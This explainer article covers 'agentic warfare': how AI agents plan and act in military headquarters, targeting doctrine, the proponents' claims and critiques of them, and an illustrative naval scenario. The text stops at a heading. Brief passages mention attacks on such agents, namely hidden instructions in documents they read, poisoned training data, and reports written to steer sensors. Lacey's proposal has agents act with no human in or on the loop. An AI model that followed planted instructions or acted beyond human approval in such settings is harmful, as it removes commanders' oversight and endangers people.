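# Agentic warfare: AI systems that plan and act in military operations

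## What is an AI agent, and how does a military headquarters make decisions?

Agentic warfare is a proposed way of fighting in which AI agents do much of the sensing, planning and coordinating in a military operation, and sometimes the acting. An AI agent is software, built around an AI model, that pursues a goal through repeated steps, using tools and memory, without a person prompting each step. The term "agentic warfare" spread from 2025, mainly through Scale AI and through writers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a research institute in Washington. Scale AI is an American company that builds such software for the Pentagon (the US Department of Defense, which also uses the name Department of War). Staff officers in military headquarters now do most of the work that these proponents would give to agents, so understanding the proposal requires knowing roughly how the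 software runs and how a headquarters makes decisions.

### From chatbot to agent

Suppose a logistics officer wants to know whether a brigade has enough fuel to move on Thursday. A chatbot runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to produce more text. It can explain how to estimate fuel consumption and do the calculation if the officer pastes in the figures. Then it stops until the officer types again. The officer still has to find the figures, notice if one is out of date and get a new one.

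An agent treats the same question as a goal. Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026) describes a cycle in which an agent interprets its goal, acts, observes the result and updates its plan. In this case, the agent works out that it needs fuel stocks, vehicle numbers and a route, and queries the logistics database. It sees that one battalion's stock report is four days old, so it asks that battalion for a new figure before calculating anything. The cycle repeats until the agent has an answer, hits a limit its builders set, or reaches a step that needs a person's approval.

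A language model only produces output such as text, so it cannot query a database by itself. When its output contains a request in an agreed format, naming a tool and the values to pass to it, an ordinary program around the model runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model receives next. The model then produces either another request or a final answer. An agent that takes fifty such steps has called its model about fifty times, each time with a longer record of the work so far.

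### The parts of an agentic system

The model chooses the next step, and the tools carry it out. Some tools only retrieve information, by searching an archive of satellite images or looking up a unit's position. Others run simulations or code. Others change something outside the software, by sending a message or turning a drone's camera toward a new spot.

An agent's memory includes a record of its current task, whose length depends on how much text the model can take in at once. It may also include a store of notes and documents from which the program fetches whatever seems relevant. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026), a paper for the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, divides an agent into modules for perception, cognition, action and learning. The learning module adjusts the agent's behavior through feedback, for instance by rewarding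 some actions and penalizing others. An agent can also behave differently without further training because its memory holds the outcome of an earlier attempt.

Larger jobs usually go to several agents at once. An orchestrator, either an agent or a conventional program, divides the task among them and combines their results. In the fuel example, one agent might collect the stock reports while another studies the route and the weather, and a third uses both results to do the calculation. Rickli and Knappe note that the agents' roles can change as the work goes on, and a person can take the orchestrator's place. The agents, together with their tools, data, permissions and monitoring, make up an agentic system.

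Permissions determine which data an agent may read, which tools it may use and which steps must wait for a person. Scale AI has the central coordinator enforce "least-privilege access", meaning that each agent gets only the access its task requires. A system's delegated authority is the set of steps it may start or complete without anyone's approval. That authority can be wider than a user realizes. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that the AI company OpenAI published in December 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues imagine an assistant that buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan after a user outside the country tells it to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake.

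Several people could have prevented the purchase, and Shavit and colleagues use the case to distinguish three roles. The model developer trains the model, which sets its general abilities and tendencies. The system deployer builds the product around the model, including its tools, standing instructions, interface, and any rule that purchases need explicit approval. The user starts the agent and gives it a goal. In a military setting, these might be an AI company, a defense contractor, and a headquarters, though one organization can fill more than one role.

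### Autonomy and agency

Rickli and Knappe distinguish autonomy from agency, though people often use "autonomous" and "agentic" interchangeably. They define autonomy as the power to act and decide independently. Agency, in a definition they take from Shavit and colleagues, is the degree to which a system can adapt to achieve a goal in complex surroundings with little direct supervision. Agency requires some autonomy, but a system can be autonomous without being agentic. Their example of a narrow system is AlphaGo, the program that DeepMind introduced in 2016 to play the board game Go. It chose its own moves and played superbly, but it had only one goal, on one board, under fixed rules.

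Agency has four components, and a system can have more or less of each. Shavit and colleagues illustrate them with everyday examples that are fairly easy to adapt to a headquarters.

Goal complexity is how hard a system's goals would be for a person to achieve and how wide a range of goals the system can handle. A program that correctly answers analytical questions about law and programming has greater goal complexity than one that only labels texts as "law" or "programming". Drafting a plan to evacuate civilians from a port is a more complex goal than labeling an incoming message as logistics or intelligence.

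Environmental complexity depends on how many fields and parties a task involves, how long the work lasts, and how many outside tools it requires. An expert at every board game handles a more complex environment than an expert at chess alone. For a military agent, a warehouse inventory is a simple environment, while a coalition operation at sea and in the air, with each ally's data on a separate network, is a very complex one.

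Adaptability is how well the system reacts to something new. A human customer-service representative can handle a new kind of request that would often defeat an automated service with fixed rules. In a military setting, an adaptable planning agent could learn that a bridge is down and reroute a convoy without a rule written for that case.

Independent execution is the extent to which the system can reliably achieve its goals with limited human intervention or supervision. A car that drives itself under certain conditions has more independent execution than one that needs a driver throughout.

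Only independent execution comes close to what most people mean by autonomy. A sea mine needs no supervision once it is in the water, but it has almost no range of goals and cannot revise a plan. Rickli and Knappe also point out that software that plans how to reach a goal has existed for decades, citing STRIPS, a planning program from 1971. They say the language model adds adaptability, since an agent built on one can pursue goals in many settings that nobody programmed it for.

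Shavit and colleagues do not draw a line between agents and other AI systems, because all four components come in degrees. Rickli and Knappe reserve "agentic" for systems that score high on all four, and note that many products sold as agents are chatbots or assistants. Other authors define the word differently. In both papers, people set the broad goals and the system pursues them. An agent in this sense need not be conscious or have a physical body.

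### The commander and the staff

A headquarters consists of a commander, who has the authority to order forces to act, and a staff, which collects information, works out options and turns the commander's decision into orders. American headquarters divide the staff into numbered sections, with a letter before the number to show the kind of headquarters. J stands for "joint" and is used by headquarters that direct more than one service, while an army division uses G and a battalion uses S. Scale AI's paper lists the eight sections of the Joint Staff in the Pentagon.

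| Section | Field | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| J1 | Personnel | Advises on manpower and readiness |
| J2 | Intelligence | Reports on adversaries and warns of attacks |
| J3 | Operations | Coordinates current operations and relays guidance to commands |
| J4 | Logistics | Oversees supply and support |
| J5 | Strategy, plans and policy | Develops strategies and plans, and assesses their risks |
| J6 | Communications and cyber | Advises on networks, computers and command systems |
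| J7 | Force development | Trains and educates the force |
| J8 | Force structure and resources | Works out what forces the country needs; runs analyses and wargames |

Commands in the field copy much of this pattern. If an enemy column starts to move, the J2 can estimate where it is going, the J4 knows how long friendly ammunition will last, and the J3 knows which units are free. The commander weighs these views and chooses what to do. Scale AI, which sells planning software, traces this division of labor to a staff system that Napoleon codified in 1803 and the Prussian army later developed. The company argues that the system is now too slow.

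Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what the operation must achieve and why, and lets them decide how.

### The planning process and courses of action

For deliberate planning, American joint doctrine gives the staff a method in seven steps, the Joint Planning Process.

1. Planning initiation: an order from above, or a change in the situation, sets the staff to work.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the headquarters must achieve, with what forces, under what limits and on what assumptions. The commander then gives guidance for the rest of the planning.
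3. Course-of-action development: the staff drafts several ways of carrying out the mission.
4. Course-of-action analysis and wargaming: the staff plays each option against the enemy's likely responses, move by move.
5. Comparison: the staff weighs the options against common criteria, such as speed, risk and the burden on supply.
6. Approval: the commander picks one option, changes it, or sends the staff back to work.
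7. Plan or order development: the staff writes out the chosen option in enough detail for subordinate units to carry it out.

A course of action is a worked-out option for carrying out a mission that the staff presents to the commander to decide on. It states who will do what, where, when and for what purpose. Doctrine asks the staff to check that each option would accomplish the mission, that the available forces can carry it out, that the result would justify the likely losses and use of resources, and that it differs in substance from the other options. Without that last check, a staff could present one real option and two obviously bad ones, making the commander's choice a formality.

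How long the steps take depends on the level of command. According to Scale AI, a plan for a whole theater of war can take up to two years, and even small changes can take months. In a crisis, the staff works much faster and adapts existing concepts instead of writing a new plan. A battalion plans individual engagements, sometimes minute by minute.

### The observe-orient-decide-act loop

Planners often describe command as a whole with a simpler model, the observe-orient-decide-act (OODA) loop. John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, developed it from his ideas about air combat. A pilot observes the other aircraft, orients himself by fitting what he sees to what he knows, decides on a maneuver and acts. His action changes the situation, so he has to observe again. If he completes this cycle faster than his opponent, the opponent ends up reacting to a situation that has already changed.

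In a headquarters, intelligence reports belong to "observe", mission analysis mostly to "orient", and comparing and approving courses of action to "decide". Issuing orders begins "act". The military term "decision advantage" comes from the same thinking and means the ability to understand, decide and act faster and better than an opponent.

The agent's cycle of interpreting, acting, observing and updating looks much like Boyd's, but an agent might complete its cycle hundreds of times, querying databases and rerunning calculations, while the headquarters is still in the orient stage of Boyd's.

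### From finding a target to assessing the strike

Targeting means choosing what to act against and matching it with a suitable means, such as a bomb, jamming or a cyber operation. A student guide from the Joint Chiefs of Staff divides the American targeting cycle into six phases. The cycle starts with the commander's objectives and desired end state. The staff then develops and prioritizes targets, which includes studying what each one does for the adversary and when it is vulnerable. In the third phase, the staff analyzes which capabilities could produce the desired effect. In the fourth, the commander decides and assigns forces. In the fifth, the assigned units plan and carry out their missions. In the sixth, the staff assesses the results, which are used in the next cycle.

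The targeting cycle involves several staff sections. In a Joint Chiefs of Staff paper on joint fires, the J2 (intelligence), J3 (operations) and J5 (plans) plan strikes and synchronize them with intelligence, movement and supply. The commander gives guidance and subordinates propose targets, which is how mission command applies to targeting.

Some targets, such as a missile launcher that drives out of a tunnel, appear too late for this deliberate preparation. The staff handles them through dynamic targeting, a quicker sequence inside the fifth phase. The doctrine of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) lists the steps as find, fix, track, target and engage, followed by an assessment of the strike. Finding means detecting something that may be a target, fixing means establishing where and what it is, and tracking means keeping it in view. The "target" step consists of choosing a weapon, checking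 the restrictions and obtaining approval, and "engage" is the strike.

Allies vary the sequence a little. In a reservation to NATO's targeting doctrine (2016), Italy adds a step, "exploit", between engagement and assessment. It also requires positive identification of the target during the fix step of dynamic targeting, before anyone chooses a weapon.

### In, on and off the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role while an automated system operates. When a person is in the loop, the system waits for them to approve each action. When a person is on the loop, the system acts by itself while the person supervises and can intervene. When a person is off the loop, the system acts without anyone taking part.

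The phrases describe single actions better than whole systems. One agentic system might search a database unsupervised, redirect a camera while an operator watches, and wait for an officer's approval before it sends an order. Writers also use the phrases loosely. Scale AI, for example, describes commanders as "on the loop" when agents present them with higher-level courses of action for decision, but a commander who must approve an option before anything happens is in the loop for that decision.

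## What do proponents mean by agentic warfare?

Proponents of agentic warfare agree that headquarters should give much of their staff work to AI agents. They disagree about how much more agents should do, and at least one foresees battles that no person could follow, let alone direct. Most also see agents as a deterrent. They argue that the country that adopts agents first will decide faster than its rivals, and that rivals who know this will hesitate to attack.

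### The history of the term

It is unclear who coined the term "agentic warfare." In 2023, Alexandr Wang, co-founder of Scale AI and its chief executive at the time, used the broader phrase "AI warfare" and called data its ammunition (Stars and Stripes, 2023). By then, Scale had installed Donovan, a chatbot meant to summarize intelligence and help commanders decide faster, on a classified network for the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps.

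The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Wang ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the new president that America must win "the AI war". According to Semafor's *Scale AI CEO to Trump* (2025), the ad pointed readers to a five-point plan for more federal investment in AI and different spending priorities. Wang's article in The Economist followed on March 4. In a passage that appears in Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, he described agentic warfare without naming it. He imagined AI agents "at the helm", adapting a battle plan in real time and taking a force "from first strike to decisive victory" before a weaker opponent understood what was happening.

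Seven weeks later, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) used the term in the title of an article for War on the Rocks, an online magazine about national security, *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?* They predicted that agents standing in for planners, logisticians and intelligence officers would soon produce options for human decision-makers within seconds of a crisis. In July, Jensen and Strohmeyer defined the term in a CSIS report, *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, as a kind of military competition in which agents work alongside human commanders to speed up their decisions and outpace an adversary.

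Scale AI published a long paper, *The Agentic Revolution in War*, in January 2026. The Washington Times (2026) reported on a new form of combat that "a high-tech company is calling" agentic warfare, so the phrase was still used mainly by its promoters. Scale AI added four policy briefs in June, including one on doctrine. *The Agentic Coalition*, also from Scale AI, adapts the argument to NATO and the European Union.

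Liikola and Blomvall (2025), in *Beyond Linear Planning*, also expect systems of many agents to change how militaries plan and decide.

### Who is making the case

Dan Tadross runs Scale AI's public-sector business, and Matthew Strohmeyer, a retired Air Force officer, leads its work on agentic warfare. In the War on the Rocks article, they disclosed "both a commercial as well as patriotic interest" in American military preeminence. Their co-author Benjamin Jensen, who is not a Scale employee, directs the Futures Lab at CSIS and holds a chair at Marine Corps University, which Stars and Stripes listed among Scale's customers in 2023.

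Scale AI and CSIS have close ties, so where they agree about agentic warfare, they are not two fully independent sources. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office paid for the CSIS report and, according to CSIS, was its only direct sponsor. That office was already a Scale customer, as Futurism's *AI Agent of Warfare* reported when Scale won a later contract for Thunderforge, a planning system. Strohmeyer co-wrote the CSIS report as a Scale director, and the research team used Scale's Donovan platform to assemble its source texts. In its own paper, Scale AI cites the CSIS report, names the Futures Lab as a research partner and thanks Jensen for hosting a roundtable on competing definitions of agentic AI.

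Scale AI also uses the term to sell software. Its product page contrasts "Current Warfare", in which decisions take days, with "Agentic Warfare", in which a decision takes minutes. In its January paper, the company urges the Pentagon to turn prototypes, including Scale's, into programs with their own long-term budgets, and asks Congress to recognize agentic warfare in the annual defense bill.

### From staff work to machine-speed war

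In the most modest sense of the term, agents are what Scale AI calls "digital staff officers". In an example from Jensen and Strohmeyer, a small intelligence team uses its agent to help work out what the enemy might do next. A second agent, which specializes in artillery and missile fire, takes the result, looks for places to strike, checks them against the stock of munitions and drafts a plan. Human experts review the agents' conclusions before they reach the commander. Jensen and Strohmeyer say agents should enhance human judgment without replacing it.

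In a more ambitious sense, agents carry out missions under a commander. Scale AI imagines one operator using agents to direct dozens of reconnaissance and strike drones, along with decoys and jamming equipment. It also accepts that systems may have to run fully autonomously for extended periods where an enemy has cut communications. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* brief on doctrine proposes three levels of authority: advise, recommend and orchestrate. The level would depend on the function, the rank of the headquarters and the consequences of a mistake. Logistics, planning and combining intelligence could take more machine support sooner, while lethal or escalatory actions would need more human judgment and legal assurance. Scale AI leaves the definitions of the three levels to the Joint Staff.

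James Lacey, a professor at the Marine Corps War College who writes in a personal capacity, goes much further. In *Humanity's Last Order*, Lacey (2026) predicts that AI will entirely control the decisive early battles of future wars, and that any military that keeps people in or on the loop will lose. His prediction depends on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every cognitive task at least as well as a person. In his scenario for Small Wars Journal, thousands of drone swarms attack at once, and command agents travel with them in case communications fail. If a swarm of 10,000 drones has ten targets and loses 1,000 drones on the first, an agent reassigns some of the rest without anyone's approval.

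Lacey would have people decide whether to start a war and write the commander's intent, which he expects to fill tens of thousands of pages. Agents would then follow it for the rest of the war. He praises Scale's paper as the only major one that comes close to recognizing how large the change will be. But he rejects its proposal that commanders supervise and step in when needed, because he thinks any pause would give the enemy time to destroy their forces. He concedes that AGI might break down when it meets something outside its training data, so he would also keep a conventional force.

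Evidence for one of these ideas barely supports the others. If an agent drafts a good supply plan overnight, that shows digital staff officers may be useful, but it is very little evidence that agents could run a battle that nobody can follow.

Scale AI's executives have also defined the term by its hoped-for result. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) define agentic warfare as "deterrence by decisional advantage". Taken literally, this definition would make a war in which both sides used agents from the first hour a failure of agentic warfare rather than an example of it.

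### "Intelligentized warfare" and the "command brain"

American proponents often cite two Chinese terms as evidence that a rival is doing the same thing. Scale AI describes "intelligentized warfare" as the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, building a force based on AI, data and autonomy. It describes a "command brain" as an AI system for planning battles. In Scale's account, intelligentized warfare covers much more than agentic warfare usually does, including truck-launched drone swarms, uncrewed boats, four-legged robots and artillery shells that correct their own course. The command brain is the closer match because it would do the planning that Scale wants to give to digital staff officers.

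Scale's account of China is weakly sourced. Scale claims that Chinese literature describes a command brain and that work on one is well underway, but the endnote cites a computer-science paper about generating agentic systems automatically and no Chinese military text. Scale also says that China has not fought a large conflict since "the Sino-Soviet war of 1979", but China's war that year was with Vietnam. Scale does mention Chinese weaknesses, including poor integration, a brittle command culture and doubts about the reliability of domestic technology.

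Jensen and Strohmeyer, whose research included Chinese doctrinal texts, conclude that the PLA aims to paralyze an opponent by disrupting its decision networks with cyberattacks, electronic warfare and long-range strikes. The PLA could do this without a command brain of its own. Such attacks could also make American AI agents a liability, and Jensen and Strohmeyer acknowledge that dependence on AI would give the PLA more to attack.

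### The central argument

The case for moving quickly comes down to four premises.

1. Agents shorten military analysis without making it worse.
2. The side that decides faster wins.
3. An opponent who can see this advantage will not attack.
4. The country that gets there first keeps its lead.

The first two alone would justify buying the software. Proponents need the third for their theory of deterrence and the fourth for their sense of urgency.

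### Do agents save time without losing quality?

Jensen and Strohmeyer expect agents to cut decision times from days to minutes, and Scale AI wants agents to revise war plans continuously. Agents can search documents and start simulations faster than officers can, but it is harder to show that the resulting plans are as good.

Jensen and Strohmeyer compared three imagined staffs that all used agents, and they call their results "only illustrative". In its paper, Scale AI describes the technology as mature and ready for immediate use, but also concedes that standard measures of AI reliability are immature. In a companion brief about personnel, it writes that "AI is unreliable without humans." Scale AI's paper recommends that the Pentagon have planning staffs with agents compete against staffs without them to learn what advantages agents bring. That experiment is sensible, and the first premise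 depends on its result.

The War on the Rocks article opens with a scene in which a logistics agent detects that iron, copper and coal prices resemble those before Japan's surprise attack on Port Arthur in 1904. An intelligence agent finds the evidence inconclusive. A planning agent still runs scenarios, alerts human planners and prompts countermeasures at the national level, all within minutes. Jensen and colleagues present this as a success, but they never reveal whether anyone was planning an attack, so the scene shows that the agents acted quickly without showing that they reached the right conclusion.

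Thousands of simulations might catch such a mistake if they do not share it. If every run assumes that a port will stay open, a hundred thousand runs will not show what happens when it closes. Tadross and Jonker would build teams from agents with different tools and reasoning engines, which should reduce shared errors, but they do not report by how much.

An article in Military Strategy Magazine identifies two assumptions behind the proposed agentic staffs. One is that language models are suitable for planning campaigns and strategy. The other is that they can handle the art of war as well as the science, so that an agent that calculates fuel needs correctly can also judge when an enemy commander is bluffing.

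Officers who argue over a plan for weeks also learn the terrain, the enemy and one another's assumptions, and they still have that knowledge when the plan fails. Faster planning could destroy this benefit, and Jensen and Strohmeyer admit that agents put it at risk.

### Does the faster side win?

Scale AI compares decision advantage to a chess game in which one player makes three moves for each of the other's. Unlike chess moves, military orders often take time to carry out. A commander who decides in ten minutes to send a brigade forward still has to wait for the brigade, its fuel and its bridging equipment. Faster decisions help most when deciding is the slowest step, as in missile defense, where older automated systems such as Aegis and Patriot already respond faster than any human chain of command could.

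Alex Weisiger, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, doubts that even AGI would produce easy victories. In *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), he argues that opponents learn to be unpredictable, so even a perfect planner will sometimes guess wrong. His example is Germany's defeat of France in 1940. The German plan was brilliant but also a gamble, because the French and British generals could have cut off the attacking army if they had understood the plan sooner. An AGI might have found the best gamble available, but it could still have lost. These limits should apply at least as strongly to today's agents, which are far less capable than AGI would be.

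Physical limits also constrain speed. Defenders who spread out, hide and give up ground slowly are very hard to break through, and even the best route through them brings heavy losses. New weapons provoke countermeasures. Weisiger notes that both sides in Ukraine have answered drones with jamming and netting, and that an army whose best equipment keeps getting destroyed can fight only as fast as it can replace it. He still expects real gains from advanced AI, especially against armies unprepared for modern battle.

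Scale AI cites Ukraine as evidence for its case. Ukraine held off a stronger enemy by fielding new technology faster than Russia could develop countermeasures, and the result, in Scale's words, is front lines that are "essentially frozen in place". Speed helped Ukraine survive, but it has not produced the quick victory that Wang described.

That example also concerns a different kind of speed. The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank, believes that the fastest side wins, but its *Offset X Evolved* (2025) describes the winner as the force that can change its equipment and tactics overnight while its opponent waits years for new purchases. Scale AI's doctrine brief gives the advantage to whichever military reorganizes fastest around people and machines working together. An army could adapt or reorganize quickly with ordinary planning software, and having excellent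 agents would not guarantee that it did either.

### Can software deter an attack?

Scale AI argues that deterrence in the twentieth century rested on the certainty that any attack would be met with overwhelming force. Decision advantage is supposed to deter by convincing a potential attacker that the attack will fail, because the defender will see it coming and respond well enough to defeat it. This requires the attacker to know about the advantage and believe it is real.

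Satellite photographs can reveal an aircraft carrier but not the quality of a planning agent, because a headquarters with excellent software looks much like one with poor software from the outside. The United States could demonstrate its agents in exercises, publish test results or use them in a war, but each would teach an opponent something about how to beat them. Scale's paper lists several methods of attack, including hidden instructions in documents that an agent will read, tampering with training data, and decoys that fool machine sensors. It reports that China already has a concept of "counter-AI warfare" built on decoys and disguise. Secrecy protects against such attacks, but a hidden capability cannot deter an opponent who does not suspect it exists. In the War on the Rocks scene, the agents' countermeasures include "digital smokescreens" to provide that secrecy.

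Jensen and colleagues expect agents to expose hostile moves short of war before those moves succeed, which they think will make adversaries doubt their plans and planners. This could work, but only after a long run of correct warnings. Even then, an adversary might blame a spy and tighten its security without giving up its aims.

### Does speed invite pre-emption?

An advantage that an opponent believes in could make a crisis more dangerous. Jensen and colleagues want a force that will detect an enemy's plan and "move first" to deter or disrupt it. An enemy who expects this has a reason to attack earlier, before the agents notice anything, or to begin by blinding them. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that a Chinese opening salvo could destroy staffs that cannot disperse and reconstitute themselves. SCSP assesses that a battlefield where everyone can see everything favors the defender but also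 raises the risk of pre-emption.

There would also be less time to correct a mistake. In The Cipher Brief's *Agentic AI and the “Human-in-the-Loop” Luxury in Modern Defense*, the columnist Joey Gagnard warns that when AI systems react to each other, the time for diplomacy could shrink from hours to milliseconds.

Lacey's proposal has the same difficulty. He wants people to make the decision to start a war, because false alarms have brought the world close to nuclear war before. But he also wants military systems to defend themselves without human authorization once an enemy attacks. A machine would then have to judge whether an attack is real, and false alarms distort that judgment.

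Weisiger is less worried because he thinks that being first will bring too little benefit to justify a pre-emptive war, and that nuclear weapons would make trying to disarm a nuclear power irrational however good the attacker's AI was. He sees a danger only if leaders believe inflated claims about what advanced AI can do immediately. Proponents of agentic warfare have made several such claims. Wang promised a decisive victory that begins with a first strike, and Jensen and colleagues call the advantage of moving first "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare" and the consequences of missing it "existential for the West".

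### Does the first mover keep its lead?

Jensen and colleagues argue that if adversaries master agents first and then reach AGI and superintelligence, the West will have no way to recover. Scale AI likewise predicts that the first nation to build agents fully into military decision-making will shape the century. But in the same paper, it calls AI "a cautionary tale of the limits of first mover advantage". American researchers and companies pioneered large language models, and Chinese models now perform nearly as well as American ones. Scale adds that China is ahead in some kinds of adoption, having launched 81 government projects using large language models in the first half of 2024.

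The admission weakens the fourth premise, since agents run on these same models. Scale can reply that a rival can copy a model more easily than it can copy years of staff training, good data and new doctrine. That is plausible and fits the doctrine brief's argument, but it makes the lead depend on using agents well, which a country could do without being first. Scale's own historical comparisons include the tank, which Britain first sent into battle in 1916, and the blitzkrieg, in which Germany used tanks to far greater effect in 1940.

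### Is agentic warfare inevitable?

Jensen and colleagues write that agentic warfare is here "whether we welcome it or not". Scale AI says machines will inevitably do more of the sensing, deciding and acting at their own speed. Lacey thinks an AI built for war at or near the level of AGI is also inevitable, and says it could arrive before Christmas.

Project Ploughshares, a Canadian peace research organization, rejects this way of thinking as "techno-determinist". It sees agentic warfare as a choice that governments can guide and limit through policy, law and ethics. It wants designers to build systems for oversight, auditing and human intervention, and to treat the human role as a design principle instead of a leftover constraint.

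Proponents reply that rivals will adopt agents anyway. Scale AI states in its doctrine brief that the PLA is "already moving in that direction". The argument has some merit, because US restraint does not bind China, and an army that cannot cope with a faster opponent has a serious problem. But the companies making this argument also profit from it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how Wang and other technology executives promoted the idea of a race with China that serves their businesses. The race may still be real, but the evidence for it should come from sources other than vendors.

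Chinese adoption would also leave open how the United States should respond. The United States could invest in decoys, protected communications and larger stocks of missiles, or confine its own agents to logistics and planning. Scale itself writes that matching or exceeding Chinese adoption matters less than using AI to counter the PLA's advantages.

Proponents assume in their recommendations that governments control the pace of adoption. Scale AI complains that only one major new AI program has become permanent at the Pentagon in nearly a decade, and asks officials and Congress to change this. It also expects that people will have to make decisions directly in individual targeting, urban operations and escalatory strikes, even if that is somewhat slower. Both sides therefore accept that governments can decide how much agents do, but they disagree about how much of that freedom a government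 keeps once its rivals have agents.

An agreement between rivals could preserve more of it. Project Ploughshares wants international bodies to develop verification and incident reporting, and Gagnard proposes a treaty under which states would verify that people still supervise each other's systems. Such a treaty would face the same obstacle as deterrence by software. Inspectors would find it much harder to confirm what an agent is allowed to do without approval than to count missiles, and the agent's owner could change those permissions with an update after the inspectors left.

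## How would agents carry an operation from first warning to action?

Agents would save time mainly by passing work to one another without waiting for a person at every step. Scale AI illustrates the need with an aircraft carrier and its escorts in a crowded strait at night. Some tankers' transponders, which report position by radio, are out of date, and some fishing boats are deliberately running dark. Hostile drones are flying just above the water, there may be a submarine, and intercepted messages suggest a missile launch inland. With alerts on every console, the crew could easily miss the real threat.

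Scale's paper covers this scene only as far as sensing. Its alerting system finds and checks threats, and its planning system drafts and tests options, but Scale says that feeding live sensor data from the first into the second is "not yet a capability". The example here joins them to show the whole sequence that proponents have in mind. Its incident, options and numbers are illustrative and don't come from a test or a real operation.

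At 2 a.m. the ships are moving at 15 knots. Thirty nautical miles ahead, an unlit fishing boat is sending short radio bursts. Its crew may be fishing or preparing to launch attack drones. The ships will reach it in two hours, which leaves time to compare plans. If drones were already close, the ships' automatic defenses would have to respond within seconds, leaving no time for most of the steps in the table.

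| Step | Input | Tool | Output | Delegated authority | Reversible? | What the commander sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect | Radio, radar and heat readings | Detection model on a ship | Alert about the radio bursts | Raise an alert | Yes | Nothing yet |
| 2. Cue a better sensor | The boat's position | Surveillance drone with an infrared camera | Images, and a 70% estimate that the boat carries attack drones | Redirect the drone within a set area | Partly: the drone can return, but it misses events elsewhere | The drone's new track |
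| 3. Rank alerts | All current alerts | Risk scoring and network controls | Ranked list, with more bandwidth for the boat | Change priorities and data rates | Partly: discarded data is gone | The top alerts, with reasons |
| 4. Draft options | Top alert, orders, fuel and weapons stocks | Database searches | Three courses of action | Read approved databases | Yes | Draft options |
| 5. Simulate | Options and assumptions about the enemy | Combat simulator | A success rate for each option | Start simulation runs | Yes | Percentages and assumptions |
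| 6. Criticize | Options and results | Checking agent and fixed rules | Objections and revised options | Return an option for revision | Yes | Objections beside each option |
| 7. Choose | Options, results, objections | Display and staff advice | A decision | None | Yes, until someone acts on it | Everything above, with the original evidence on request |
| 8. Issue orders | The decision | Order templates and messaging software | Orders and new tasks for units | Draft orders, and send them after approval | Sometimes: a ship can turn back, but a fired missile cannot | Orders awaiting approval |
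| 9. Revise | Reports from ships and sensors | The tools of steps 4 to 6 | Updated options | Rerun the analysis | Yes, until new orders go out | What changed, and why |

These permissions are fairly cautious, and a navy could set them differently. Scale suggests that a high degree of autonomy may be justified when an effect is time-critical, tightly bounded or largely reversible. These conditions can conflict. For example, shooting down an incoming missile is time-critical but irreversible.

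### From a radio burst to a ranked alert

A detection agent is a small program that runs on or near a sensor. It compares raw readings with a baseline of what is normal in that place and raises an alert when the difference passes a threshold. In this strait, unlit fishing boats are normal and trigger nothing, but radio bursts that resemble a drone's control link are unusual enough to raise an alert. Operators can adjust the threshold, but raising it to reduce the flood of alerts makes the agent miss more threats.

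The next step is cross-cueing, in which one sensor's alert directs another sensor to the same spot. The detection agent passes the boat's position to an orchestrator, which sends a surveillance drone to look with its infrared camera. Cheap sensors can therefore watch a wide area while the few good ones focus on small parts of it. In Scale AI's design, agents can also predict a target's path, point a camera ahead of it and move sensors to remove blind spots. The surveillance drone's camera picks up four warm shapes on the boat's deck, and an image-recognition model estimates a 70 percent chance that they are attack drones.

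Militaries already have software that combines sensor readings at machine speed, but Scale criticizes it for following fixed rules and lacking context. An agent could connect the radio bursts to last week's intelligence report about converted fishing boats, which the older software would probably never use. But if agents use written reports this way, a report can influence where a camera points, and an opponent might write one for that purpose.

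The orchestrator ranks the fishing boat, the possible submarine, the hint of a missile launch and a tanker whose position is out of date by how dangerous and urgent each appears. It also estimates how useful more data on each would be, because the network cannot carry everything. If the network has room for one high-resolution video feed, the orchestrator uses it for the fishing boat and cuts the sonar data on the possible submarine to brief summaries.

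Reducing a data feed can do permanent harm, even though it looks routine. If the submarine is real, the missing sonar data might have revealed it, and that data is lost unless the sensor kept a copy. The commander should therefore be able to see which feeds the orchestrator has reduced, as well as which alert it put first.

Detection can also get worse when the light changes, even with the same software. Scale AI recounts a 2020 experiment in which the Pentagon's Joint AI Center added recognition software to security cameras. In bright daylight or full darkness, the software was at least as good as human operators at spotting intruders. At dawn and dusk it was so much worse that the center recommended full staffing and even switching the software off. The cameras guarded perimeters, so the result is limited evidence about accuracy at sea. But a fleet that enters a strait at 2 a.m. may leave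 it at dawn, and its commander would need to know if detection became less reliable then.

### From an alert to a set of options

Planning agents now look up the commander's orders, the chart, fuel, weapons and available aircraft, as a staff would. They then draft three courses of action.

- Option A: a helicopter fires on the boat before it can launch anything.
- Option B: the ships turn east to pass farther away, and jam the drones' control link if any take off.
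- Option C: a helicopter lights up the boat and questions its crew by radio.

Language models can write plans like these in seconds, but a plan that reads well can still be impossible to carry out. *IFPV* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual faults as actions that conflict, use more resources than the force has, or require movements that no vehicle could make. In the paper's research system, from Zhengzhou University in China, a pathfinder agent explores routes, an analyst assesses the situation, and a planner coordinates the vehicles and weapons. A validator then checks the plan against hard limits before it runs in a simulator. In the strait, a validator would reject a version of option C in which the helicopter lacked the fuel to return.

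Huang and colleagues report that, in simulation, their multi-agent system had 19.4 percent more mission success and 41.7 percent lower operational cost than a language model that planned in a single step. This is some evidence for dividing the work among agents, but the single-step planner is a fairly weak baseline, and a comparison with human planners would be much more informative.

Scale says its planning system has three layers: a plain-language interface for planners, agents that call tools and combine the answers, and validated simulation models. Thunderforge, its prototype for two American commands, will combine language models with simulations and "interactive agent-based wargaming", according to a government statement that Defense One (2025) reported.

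### How a simulation produces a probability

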